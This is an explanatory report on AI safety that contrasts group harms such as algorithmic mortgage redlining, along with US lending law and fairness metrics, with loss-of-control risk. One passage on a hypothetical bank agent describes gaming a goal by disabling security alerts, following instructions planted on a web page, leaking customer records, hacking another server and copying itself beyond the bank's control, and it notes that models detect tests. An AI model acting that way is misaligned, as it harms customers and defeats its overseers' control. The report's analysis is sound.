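# Preventing harm to specific groups and preventing existential catastrophe: how the two aims of AI safety differ and how each is measured

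## Two kinds of harm that AI safety is asked to prevent

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. The definition does not specify who is harmed or how large the harm is.

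AI safety is asked to prevent both group harms and existential catastrophes. A group harm falls on people because they belong to a social group, or falls disproportionately on that group. For example, a bank's lending software might refuse mortgages to families who could repay them, because they live in a neighbourhood where most residents are Black. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Extinction is the plainest example, as in the scenario where an AI system escapes human control and humanity dies out.

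American lenders practised redlining, which means refusing or restricting loans and services to an area because of who lives there, long before they had computers. Many people trace the word to maps made during the Great Depression by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that took over mortgages from struggling lenders. By 1936 it had bought a tenth of all non-farm mortgages in the country, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021). Between 1935 and 1940 the agency mapped 239 cities and graded their neighbourhoods from A, the safest for lenders, to D, the riskiest, which it coloured red. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, by Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, shows that the graders considered the race and origin of residents as well as the age and price of the houses.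 According to the notes on one D area in Tacoma, Washington, it might have earned a "low yellow" (a weak C) but for its Black and foreign families.

*New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) found that HOLC lent widely in the neighbourhoods its maps marked red, and to Black homeowners. The exclusion it documents came from a different agency, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured private lenders against borrowers who stopped paying. The FHA rated neighbourhoods block by block with its own method, which it was using before HOLC drew its maps and hardly changed afterwards. The popular story that lenders looked up an address on the map and refused anyone in the red therefore needs correcting. The FHA's manuals of the 1930s and 1940s listed "undesirable racial or nationality groups" among the things an underwriter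 should look for. By 1949 the agency insured the mortgages on a third of newly built homes, so a neighbourhood it avoided lost a good deal of credit. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* calls the FHA the architect of federally sponsored redlining from 1934 until the 1960s.

Aaronson and colleagues compared nearby blocks on either side of a boundary on the HOLC maps, and used similar boundaries elsewhere to adjust for differences that existed before the maps. They estimate that the maps could account for 15 to 30 percent of the gap in homeownership between D and C neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980, and for 40 percent of the gap in house values. Many of the effects fade after 1970. They also found effects in the same direction when they compared cities just above 40,000 inhabitants, which the agency mapped, with cities just below, which it did not.

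These estimates are hard to reconcile with the finding of Fishback and colleagues that the maps had little effect on where either federal programme did business. If both are right, the maps must have affected neighbourhoods mainly through private lenders, and historians disagree about how many private lenders saw them. Some stress that the government allowed only 50 to 60 copies of each map. Others reply that it sent lenders instructions for drawing similar maps. The evidence that grading neighbourhoods by their residents did lasting harm is stronger than the evidence that these particular maps did.

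Congress banned racial redlining in section 805 of the *Fair Housing Act* (1968), which covers banks and other lenders that discriminate in refusing loans to buy, build or repair a home, or in setting the terms of those loans. The ban's current wording is in the United States Code's *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (2023). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covered other kinds of credit. It originally banned discrimination only by sex and marital status, though people often cite it as a ban on racial discrimination. Amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, as the White House's *H.R. 6516* (1976), a staff memorandum to President Ford, explains. The Federal Reserve Board now defines redlining, in words that Federal Reserve History quotes, as a form of illegal disparate treatment (treating someone worse because of group membership),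 and includes unequal terms of credit as well as unequal access to it.

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction fear that developers will build systems more capable than any person or institution, that these systems will act against human interests, and that nobody will be able to stop them. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Extinction is not part of this definition.

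### One bank, one model, two jobs

An imaginary bank that runs a single large language model can illustrate both harms. A large language model is an AI model that developers train on huge amounts of text to do language tasks. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions, and developers then refine its behaviour with further training. Its answers depend on the text it learned from and on the prompt, which is the instructions and data a user gives it.

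The bank's loan staff paste a mortgage application into the model, which returns "approve" or "refuse". The computing department uses the same model as an agent, which is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human oversight. The goal might be to update the payment software, and the bank lets the agent write and run code, open files and use the internet. Only the instructions, tools and permissions differ between the two jobs. Bengio and colleagues use "model" for the trained program alone and "system" for the program together with everything around it, so this bank has one model and two systems.

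Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, varied the stated race and credit score on real mortgage applications and asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Among applicants with average credit scores, their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was 13.3 points among applicants with low scores. The model also proposed interest rates that were on average 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

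Removing race from the loan application did not reliably eliminate these gaps. They returned when Bowen and colleagues left race out but included names that people associate with Black or white Americans, and again when the only clue was the city. Repayment records did not justify the difference either, since Black and white borrowers in the data fell behind on their loans at similar rates. The size of the approval gap in credit score points is less settled. The paper puts it at about 52, while *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, a later set of slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues, puts it at 120.

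This is only limited evidence about banks. The researchers do not expect lenders to hand underwriting to an off-the-shelf model, and GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. They found similar patterns in eight models of several generations from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models are free of the problem, though only a new test could settle that. A lender can also produce such gaps without a language model. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of loan pricing at an online lender, found consequential racial and gender disparities from an algorithm that was neutral on its face. The audit did not cover who was refused a loan.

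In the computing department, the bank might tell the agent to bring the number of open security alerts down to zero. The agent could do this by repairing the faults or by switching off the alerts. Researchers call this problem goal misspecification, meaning that the written objective doesn't fully capture the intended one. A criminal might also plant instructions on a web page that the agent reads while working. Because the agent has internet access, a failure could also affect people and systems outside the bank. The agent could send customer records to strangers, break into another company's server to finish a task, or copy the model onto machines that the bank does not control.

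Most of these would be ordinary computer accidents, expensive and recoverable. For one of them to grow into a threat to humanity, the agent would need far greater abilities than payment software calls for, and it would have to evade everyone trying to shut it down and do damage on a world scale. The example does not depend on any of this being likely. It includes the agent because a loss-of-control scenario would have to begin with an AI system acting by itself on an open network, and because at the scale of one bank we can still describe concretely what to test for and what a precaution would do.

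### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is a loss that somebody suffers, such as a home that a family could not buy, or a death. A hazard is any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and it may never cause any. Showing the model an applicant's name is a hazard, and so is the agent's open connection to the internet. Probability is how likely something is, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Risk, in the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, is the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The definition does not fix how to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply:

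risk = probability × severity

Suppose 10,000 Black people with average credit scores apply to the bank in a year, and its model behaves as GPT-4 Turbo did in the experiment. We would expect 0.085 × 10,000, or 850, extra refusals. At the end of the year, an auditor could compare approval rates in the bank's files to check whether that figure was about right.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of AI wiping out humanity in a given year is one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the same formula gives 8,000 expected deaths a year. The actual number would be zero in nearly every year and eight billion in the year the catastrophe happened. A decade of records without a catastrophe would not show whether the annual chance was one in a million or one in a thousand. Unlike the probability in the loan example, this one can't be estimated by counting cases, because there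 are none.

### Two senses of "measure"

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of an AI system's performance, abilities, weaknesses or likely effects, made before or after its release. The mortgage experiment is one example. Evaluations usually produce a number, which is called a "measure", but the word can also mean a step taken to prevent harm. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues uses it in both senses: algorithmic efficiency is "a set of measures" of the computing resources an algorithm uses, and a safeguard is "a protective measure" against harm.

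To avoid confusion, this report uses "metric" for a number meant to show how far an aim is met, and "safeguard" for an action, technique or rule meant to prevent harm. A bank, for example, would use a metric to check how well it is meeting an aim and install a safeguard to try to do better.

Bowen and colleagues used both a metric and a safeguard. Their metric was the approval gap, which was 8.5 points. Their safeguard was an instruction in the prompt telling the model to "use no bias". It eliminated the approval gap but only reduced the gap in interest rates from 35 basis points to 14. A bank that looked only at approvals would therefore see no gap, even though its model still recommended higher rates for Black borrowers. The agent would need a different metric and safeguard. The metric might be the share of test runs in which it does something outside its permissions, and the safeguard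 might be sandboxing, which means limiting its access to the internet and to files so that it can affect less of the outside world.

Metrics and safeguards also fail in different ways. A metric fails when it gives a good result even though the harm is still occurring, perhaps because it measures the wrong thing or because the test was unlike real use. Unrealistic tests are a current concern for agents, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment. A safeguard fails when the harm happens despite it. Worse, it may cause another harm that nobody was watching for.

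A "measure" can be a metric or a safeguard, so asking whether a measure against redlining can fail against extinction, or the other way round, raises two questions. If the bank's model scores well on a metric for one aim, does that tell us anything about the other? And if the bank adopts a safeguard that works for one aim, does it lower the risk of the other harm, raise it, or leave it unchanged?

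## What counts as harm to a specific group

A harm counts as a group harm if people suffer it because they belong to a social group, or if it falls disproportionately on such a group. It is disproportionate if the group's share of the harm is larger than its share of the people exposed to it. If Black applicants make up 30 percent of the imaginary bank's mortgage applicants and 50 percent of those it refuses, the refusals count as a group harm, whatever the reason for them.

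In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls a group socially salient if being seen as a member affects how others treat a person in a wide range of settings. Groups defined by race, sex or religion meet this definition, but people with seven-letter surnames do not. The definition covers only who bears a loss, not whether anyone acted wrongly or broke the law.

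### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues is close to a pure case of disparate treatment, because the applications that fared worse differed only in the stated race. Disparate impact arises when a rule names no group but burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. The US Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required a high-school diploma and certain test scores. These requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and the employer could not show that they were related to job performance.

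A disparate-impact claim therefore requires more than an unequal result. In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the Fair Housing Act, adopted a three-step test, described in National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026). Suppose the bank refuses all mortgages below $100,000. A borrower who sues must first prove that this policy has a discriminatory effect, perhaps because houses in Black neighbourhoods cost less. The bank can answer that the policy is necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest, for example because small loans lose money. The borrower can still win by proving that another policy, such as a fee on small loans, would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

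HUD (2026) now argues against this kind of liability in a notice about the programmes it funds. It reasons that an organisation can't tell whether it is at risk without studying its outcomes by race, and that it may then adjust its decisions by race to even out those outcomes, which is disparate treatment. The concern has some merit, but a bank that replaces its $100,000 floor with a fee applies the new rule to everyone, even if it chose that rule with race in mind. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether such a choice is itself objectionable.

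### How a model that never sees race can redline

A proxy is information that can stand in for other information because the two are correlated. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode is a proxy for race. Suppose the bank trains a small scoring model on the past decisions of its loan officers. Among applicants with identical finances, the officers approved 80 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants. The bank deletes race from the files and keeps the postcode.

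| | North postcode | South postcode |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 900 | 200 |
| Black applicants | 100 | 800 |
| Share approved by the officers | 77% | 56% |

Because everyone's finances are the same, only the postcode helps the model predict the officers' decisions. It learns that an applicant from North had a 77 percent chance of approval (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50) and an applicant from South a 56 percent chance (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50). If the bank approves everyone whose predicted chance is above 60 percent, it accepts all of North and refuses all of South. It then approves 900 of 1,100 white applicants (82 percent) and 100 of 900 Black applicants (11 percent). The gap in approval rates grows from 30 points under the officers to 71 under the model, even though the model never saw race. The bank also refuses 200 white applicants because of where they live, as a redlining lender would.

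The sharp cut-off makes this example extreme. A lender can also train its model on repayment instead of past approvals, so that it no longer imitates the officers. The officers' prejudice can still affect the data, because the lender has no repayment records for the applicants they turned away. Deleting the postcode as well may not help much if a school, an employer or a shopping habit carries the same information. A language model can learn such connections from ordinary text, without any loan files, which is presumably why the gap in the mortgage experiment came back when the only clue was a city.

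An officer who chooses postcodes as a model input in order to exclude Black families commits disparate treatment. If a developer includes postcodes because they improve the predictions, the resulting model could look identical, but it could be challenged only as disparate impact.

### Loans refused and people demeaned

In these examples, someone loses a loan. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, called this a harm of allocation in her 2017 lecture *The Trouble with Bias*, meaning that a system withholds an opportunity or a resource. A harm of representation occurs when a system depicts a group in a way that lowers its standing. For example, the bank might ask its model for short stories to train staff to spot fraud, and the model might give nearly every fraudster a Nigerian name. The stories themselves don't deny anyone a loan, so there are no refused applicants to count.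 The damage depends on what readers come to believe, and it may lead to a harm of allocation if staff begin to treat Nigerian applicants with more suspicion.

American credit law restricts speech mainly when it could keep someone from getting a loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, prohibits lenders from discouraging applicants on grounds such as race or age, for instance by telling a retired man not to bother applying. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) narrowed the ban to statements that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic, so it would not cover the fraud stories.

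### What makes discrimination wrong

Philosophers who agree that redlining was wrong disagree about whether the wrong depends on someone else faring better. Deborah Hellman's *Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016) distinguishes a comparative conception, on which the wrong lies in how one person's treatment compares with another's, from an independent conception, on which the victim did not receive something she was entitled to regardless of how others were treated.

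Some accounts hold that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) argues that the discriminator fails to give proper weight to the other person's interests or to her standing as someone who runs her own life. This wrong is not comparative, because it doesn't depend on how anyone else is treated. A loan officer who despises Black applicants disrespects each of them even if no white person ever applies, although calling his conduct discrimination requires a comparison with someone, real or hypothetical, who is treated better. Hellman's earlier book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) holds that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, which depends on history and social context and does not require a bad intention. Her account is harder to classify as comparative or non-comparative, because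 it begins with a distinction between people, but the insult to those it demeans doesn't depend on how well the others do.

Eidelson's version is hard to apply to software, because a scoring model has no attitude to anybody. Any disrespect must come from the people who built it, or who kept it running after they learned of the gap. If they took reasonable care and nobody knew of the gap, there was no disrespect on his account, even if many families lost the chance of a home. Hellman's version handles this case better, because a practice can demean people without anyone meaning it to.

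Other philosophers start from the undeserved disadvantage. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it harms people. He measures the harm against how the victim would have fared without the discrimination, so she can be harmed even if nobody else did better. Shlomi Segall, in *What's So Bad about Discrimination?* (2012), objects to discrimination because it denies people equal opportunity, which involves comparing their opportunities with other people's. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, also uses a comparative principle. It comes from the political philosopher John Rawls and holds that people of similar ability should have roughly equal prospects, whatever their race, sex or class.

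These accounts easily cover accidental disparate impact. They less easily explain what is special about groups, since a man who spent his savings on an unlucky illness also has an undeserved disadvantage when he applies for a loan. They also do little to explain what is wrong with one bank insulting an applicant if the next bank gives him a cheaper loan. A further objection to the comparative versions is that a bank could satisfy them by refusing everybody.

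Owen Fiss argued in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976) that the law should stop state practices that aggravate or prolong the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group. Sophia Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality* (2020), treats subordination as one of several wrongs, alongside the denial of freedoms and of basic goods. Subordination involves a comparison between groups, but not necessarily between a bank's customers. A bank that operates only in a Black neighbourhood and rejects most applicants may worsen Black people's subordinate position even if no white person applies. If the wrong is subordination, a bank that refused a white man for being white would do him a lesser or different wrong, which many people would not accept.

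Lawyers have a related disagreement, which Gabriel describes using terms from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. Under anticlassification, the law should remove unfairness that comes from decision makers' choices, while under antisubordination it should remove the inequality of status itself. HUD's complaint about adjusting outcomes by race is an anticlassification argument, and Gabriel's Rawlsian principle is closer to antisubordination. The disrespect accounts best fit the first condition in the definition of group harm, and the other accounts best fit the second. Keeping both conditions lets people count harms without first choosing between the theories.

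### Three hard cases

Suppose members of an ethnic minority default on 8 percent of their mortgages and everyone else on 4 percent. The bank judges each applicant by income, debts and repayment history, and so refuses a larger share of minority applicants. A refusal is arguably no loss to someone who would have defaulted and lost the house. The group harm falls on the minority applicants who would have repaid. If the bank refuses a larger share of them than of other applicants who would have repaid, the harm meets the second condition.

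It may still be neither illegal nor wrong. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate interest, so under HUD's test the case would depend on whether the bank could avoid them by judging applicants in a way that excludes fewer people. On Eidelson's account the bank has probably done nothing wrong, because it looked at each person's own record. On the Rawlsian view it matters why the group defaults more. If its members inherited less and have no savings for a bad month, their disadvantage is unchosen. Gabriel also quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's point that a lender who labels someone a risk, and charges them more for the loan as a result, makes default more likely. Lenders would then have partly caused the group's higher default rate. In any case, the bank may not use ethnicity itself to predict default, however well it does so, because under CFPB's rules age is the only protected characteristic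 that a credit-scoring system may include as a variable.

Now suppose the model refuses six in ten creditworthy applicants from every group. This is a harm, and on an independent conception it might be a wrong, but it is a group harm only if one group loses more than another. That can happen even when refusal rates are equal. If white applicants can walk to another bank and Black applicants have no other bank nearby, the same refusal rate harms Black applicants more.

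The last case is a model that refuses people who have been in prison. They are a social group on Lippert-Rasmussen's test, since employers, landlords and neighbours often treat them differently after learning that they were in prison. Neither the Fair Housing Act nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists them as a protected group, but the refusals are still a group harm. If the definition depended on the legal lists, racial redlining would not have been a group harm until Congress banned it.

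A model can also single out people who share only a pattern in the data, such as typing their applications in capital letters. Under the definition used here, these people suffer an arbitrary harm but not a group harm, unless the typing habit is a proxy for something like age. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that the law should protect some groups that algorithms create.

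### US lending law at the end of 2026

Disparate treatment in lending remains illegal throughout the United States, but liability for disparate impact now depends on the kind of loan and the state. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to ABA Banking Journal's *HUD proposes to remove disparate impact from Fair Housing Act rule* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have since removed disparate impact from their documents and examinations.

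The biggest change is to the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all kinds of credit. From 1977 the regulation had recognised the "effects test", under which a lender's results could establish discrimination. The CFPB deleted the test in a rule that came into force on 21 July 2026. A criterion that is neutral on its face now breaks the regulation only if it works as a proxy that somebody designed or applied intending to help or hurt people because of a protected characteristic. The postcode model would be lawful under this rule as long as nobody at the bank intended its effect.

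CFPB's main argument is that the credit act's text does not refer to the consequences of actions. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that antidiscrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to consequences as well as the mindset of the people acting, and when this fits the law's purpose. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, CFPB's opponents reply that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that the Court used the same language in *Griggs*.

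The legislative history supports the opponents. A Senate committee reported in 1976 that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB acknowledges this evidence but gives more weight to the text. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit, and courts, not agencies, make the final decision on what a statute means.

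CFPB also accepts that its rule may reduce some consumers' legal protections or make it harder for them to get credit, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Many of the people who wrote to CFPB to oppose the change argued that claims based on effects matter more as lenders adopt AI. The postcode example supports their argument, since a borrower would struggle to prove intent behind a pattern that a model found by itself.

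The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations challenged the rule in a Washington court in May. They did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment Schedule*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

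The Fair Housing Act separately protects mortgage applicants, and the 2015 decision held that it allows disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its own disparate-impact regulation and leaving the interpretation to the courts. This was still only a proposal in August, when HUD reopened it for comment. Deleting the regulation would not overturn the 2015 decision, so a family refused a mortgage because of the postcode model could still sue over the model's effects. If the family were refused a car loan instead, they would have to persuade a court that CFPB has misread the credit act.

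State law may help both families. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules against discrimination. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general declared in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending.

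EU legislation itself bans what Europeans call indirect discrimination, so a regulator could not remove the ban by rewriting its own rules. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers apparently neutral practices that put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. It applies to services available to the public and requires no proof of intention. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read. The EU's Court of Justice held that a local shopkeeper could rely on the directive although she was not Roma. In Europe, the 200 white applicants in the South postcode could try the same argument.

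## How harm to groups is measured

American regulators look for redlining mainly in data that lenders must report. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975, most mortgage lenders report every application they receive, with the applicant's race, the outcome and the census tract of the property. The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of each tract, an area of a few thousand people. Without reading loan files, an examiner can therefore calculate what share of a bank's applications come from tracts where most residents belong to minorities.

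That share means little by itself, because a bank in a mostly white county will receive few such applications however it behaves. Examiners therefore compare it with the share at similar lenders in the same area. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2022), one of the organisations now suing the CFPB, says in its guidance that a lender's redlining risk is high when its share of applications or loans differs from its peers' by a statistically significant amount, meaning more than chance would plausibly produce. Suspicion increases if a map shows that the bank's loans surround a minority neighbourhood but are largely absent inside it.

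Examiners treat such a gap as the start of an inquiry. The FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, in an edition that five agencies issued before 2011, lists six steps. The examiner finds the minority areas in the lender's market, checks whether the lender excludes or underserves them, and finds the non-minority areas that it treats better. The examiner then looks just outside the market for minority areas that the lender may have avoided on purpose. The lender explains the difference, and the examiner judges whether the explanation is credible and gathers other evidence on whether the lender intended to discriminate. Examiners drop areas with little demand for credit from the analysis.

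Lenders rarely admit openly to redlining, though a policy of not lending "north of 110th Street" would count as an open admission if local people understood it to mean the Hispanic area. The procedures class redlining as disparate treatment, so the figures serve as evidence that a lender treated areas differently. This meant regulators could keep using the figures after abandoning disparate impact.

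The Justice Department and the CFPB made this comparison in a case against Fairway Independent Mortgage Corporation, the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender in 2022, over its business around Birmingham, Alabama. Between 2018 and 2022, 3.7 percent of Fairway's applications were for properties in majority-Black areas, compared with 12.2 percent for its peers. In areas where at least 80 percent of residents were Black, it made loans at less than one-eighth of its peers' rate. All its offices were in majority-white areas, and it sent less than 3 percent of its advertising mail to majority-Black areas. Fairway settled in October 2024, so no court tested the allegations. It agreed to pay $8 million, most of it to subsidise loans in Black neighbourhoods, plus a $1.9 million penalty.

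Atlanta Black Star's *'Ensley is the GHETTO. LOL!'* reports that the complaint against Fairway counted 10,247 applications and 7,913 loans, with 3.3 percent of the loans in majority-Black areas. From these figures, we calculate that about 379 applications from majority-Black areas led to about 261 loans, a success rate of 69 percent, compared with 78 percent everywhere else. These are not quite approval rates, because some applicants withdraw. Looking only at applicants' outcomes would have shown a modest gap, but most of the shortfall was in people who never applied. If Fairway had drawn the same share of its applications from those areas as its peers did, it would have received about 1,250.

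Federal agencies now bring fewer cases of this kind. National Law Review's *CFPB Spent 2025 Reversing Fair Lending Efforts, Bureau Said in Annual Report* says that the CFPB limits itself to "proven, intentional racial discrimination with actual, identifiable victims" and referred no lending discrimination cases to the Justice Department in 2025. Redlining statistics fit that standard badly because people who did not apply are hard to identify. The Justice Department has also asked courts to end older settlements early. American Banker's *DOJ quietly axes more redlining settlements with lenders* reports that courts had ended five of fifteen. In August 2026 a judge refused to end a sixth, with Lakeland Bank in New Jersey, because the bank had paid out only about 65 percent of its $12 million loan subsidy fund, according to Law360's *Feds Lose Bid To End Redlining Order For Lakeland Bank* (2026).

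### Comparing approvals and errors

Analysts use parity metrics, which compare a rate between groups, to measure how a lender treats the people who do apply. The simplest is the approval-rate ratio, the approval rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured one. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact. Federal agencies published the rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring tests, and analysts have borrowed it for lending, where it has no special legal force. Demographic parity is stricter and requires equal approval rates, or a ratio of 1.

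Approval rates don't show why applicants were refused. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) found that the gaps in denial rates in 2018 and 2019 mortgage data shrank by roughly half after controls for differences between applicants, such as their credit scores. For several groups, even an unrecorded factor as closely tied to race and to approval as the credit score would not explain the remaining gap. Illegal discrimination may explain part of that gap, but data of this kind cannot show how much.

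Three other metrics take repayment into account:

- The true-positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay that the lender approves.
- The false-positive rate is the share of applicants who would default that the lender approves.
- Precision is the share of approved applicants who go on to repay.

A lender can try to equalise any of them between groups. Suppose the imaginary bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and its model produces the following decisions.

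| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Applicants who would default | 400 | 600 |
| Approved, and would repay | 480 | 320 |
| Approved, and would default | 120 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 40% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 13.3% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

A creditworthy applicant has the same 80 percent chance of a loan in either group, and an approved borrower is equally likely to repay. Yet the approval rate is 60 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B, a ratio of 0.67, which is below four-fifths. The false-positive rates also differ, since applicants who would default get a loan 30 percent of the time in group A and 13.3 percent of the time in group B. Whether this difference hurts group B depends on whether a loan that ends in default benefits the borrower, which is doubtful if they lose their house.

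Whether there is a group harm here depends on who counts as exposed to it. If all applicants count, the refusals fall disproportionately on Group B, which makes up half of the applicants but receives 600 of the 1,000 refusals. If only people who would have repaid count, the model refuses one in five from each group, so neither is refused at a higher rate.

The table also contains numbers that no real bank has, because a bank never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore has to estimate the true-positive and false-positive rates, perhaps from how those people did with other lenders, or from a trial in which it approves a few applicants it would normally turn down. It can calculate the approval ratio straight away, and precision after a few years, once it has seen whether its borrowers repay.

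### Why the metrics conflict

The bank cannot repair the table by building a somewhat better model, because the conflict follows from arithmetic. Write p for the share of a group who would repay, t for the true-positive rate, f for the false-positive rate and v for precision. Out of every applicant in the group, a fraction t × p are approved repayers and a fraction f × (1 − p) are approved defaulters. Precision is the repayers' part of that total:

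v = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

Solving for the false-positive rate gives

f = t × [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v]

In group A, f is 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.25, or 30 percent, and in group B it is 0.8 × 0.667 × 0.25, or 13.3 percent. If t and v are the same in both groups, f must differ whenever p does, unless the model never lends to anyone who would default (v = 1) or never approves a creditworthy applicant (t = 0). The approval rate is t × p / v, so with equal t and v the ratio of approval rates equals the ratio of repayment rates, here 0.4 to 0.6, and the model cannot satisfy demographic parity either.

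Alexandra Chouldechova published the relation between these rates in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), following a dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, ProPublica reporters found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. The software's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

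A lender might hope to avoid the problem by using a graded score instead of a yes or no. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed that this does not help. Suppose the scores are calibrated, meaning that of the people who score 0.7 in each group, 70 percent repay, and so on for every score. The average score in a group then equals its repayment rate p. Suppose also that repayers average the same score x in both groups, and defaulters the same score y. Then

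p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p). Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, so that the score predicts everyone perfectly.

The bank can still choose to satisfy a different metric. To reach a ratio of 0.8, it could approve 80 more people from group B. Only 80 of the 600 people it had refused in that group would repay. If the newly approved applicants repay at that average rate, about 11 will repay and 69 will default, and precision in group B will drop from 80 percent to 69 percent. Applicants whom the model ranked just below the cut-off would probably repay somewhat more often than the average. The bank could also reach 0.8 by refusing another 100 people from group A, but this would not give anyone else in group B a loan.

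Which measure to use depends partly on the cause of the disparity. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) separates disparities that a model copies from prejudiced past decisions from those that arise because the groups' finances differ. If loan officers turned down reliable Black applicants and the model learned to imitate them, correcting the model remedies the discrimination. If one group has lower incomes and savings, equal denial rates may still leave most of the wealth gap in place, and the remedy may lie outside the bank. People who object to discrimination because it keeps a group subordinate have reason to watch the approval ratio even in the second case. Those who want each person judged on their own record will care more about the true-positive rate.

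None of this difficulty comes from a shortage of data. If the two groups really had the same approval rate, chance alone would typically move the observed gap by about

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The gap in the table is 20 points, about nine times as large, and luck would produce it less than once in a billion such samples. With 2,000 decisions the bank would also have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points.

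### Question sets and decision prompts

Loan records exist only after a system has been used, so a developer who wants to test a language model before release has to invent the cases. The oldest approach still in wide use is a set of questions with known answers. *BBQ* (2021), by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, contains 58,492 such questions, built from hand-written templates about stereotypes concerning age, race, disability and other characteristics. The answer choices for each question are two people and an "unknown" option. Half of the contexts are ambiguous, with too little information to answer the question, and the other half include the missing information.

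*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives an example in which a 72-year-old takes a seat at the back of a concert hall while their grandson asks for one at the front. The question is who was hearing impaired. The expected answer is the grandson, presumably because he wanted to sit closer. A model that picks the 72-year-old has followed a stereotype instead of the clue. Without the seating details, the correct answer would be that there is not enough information.

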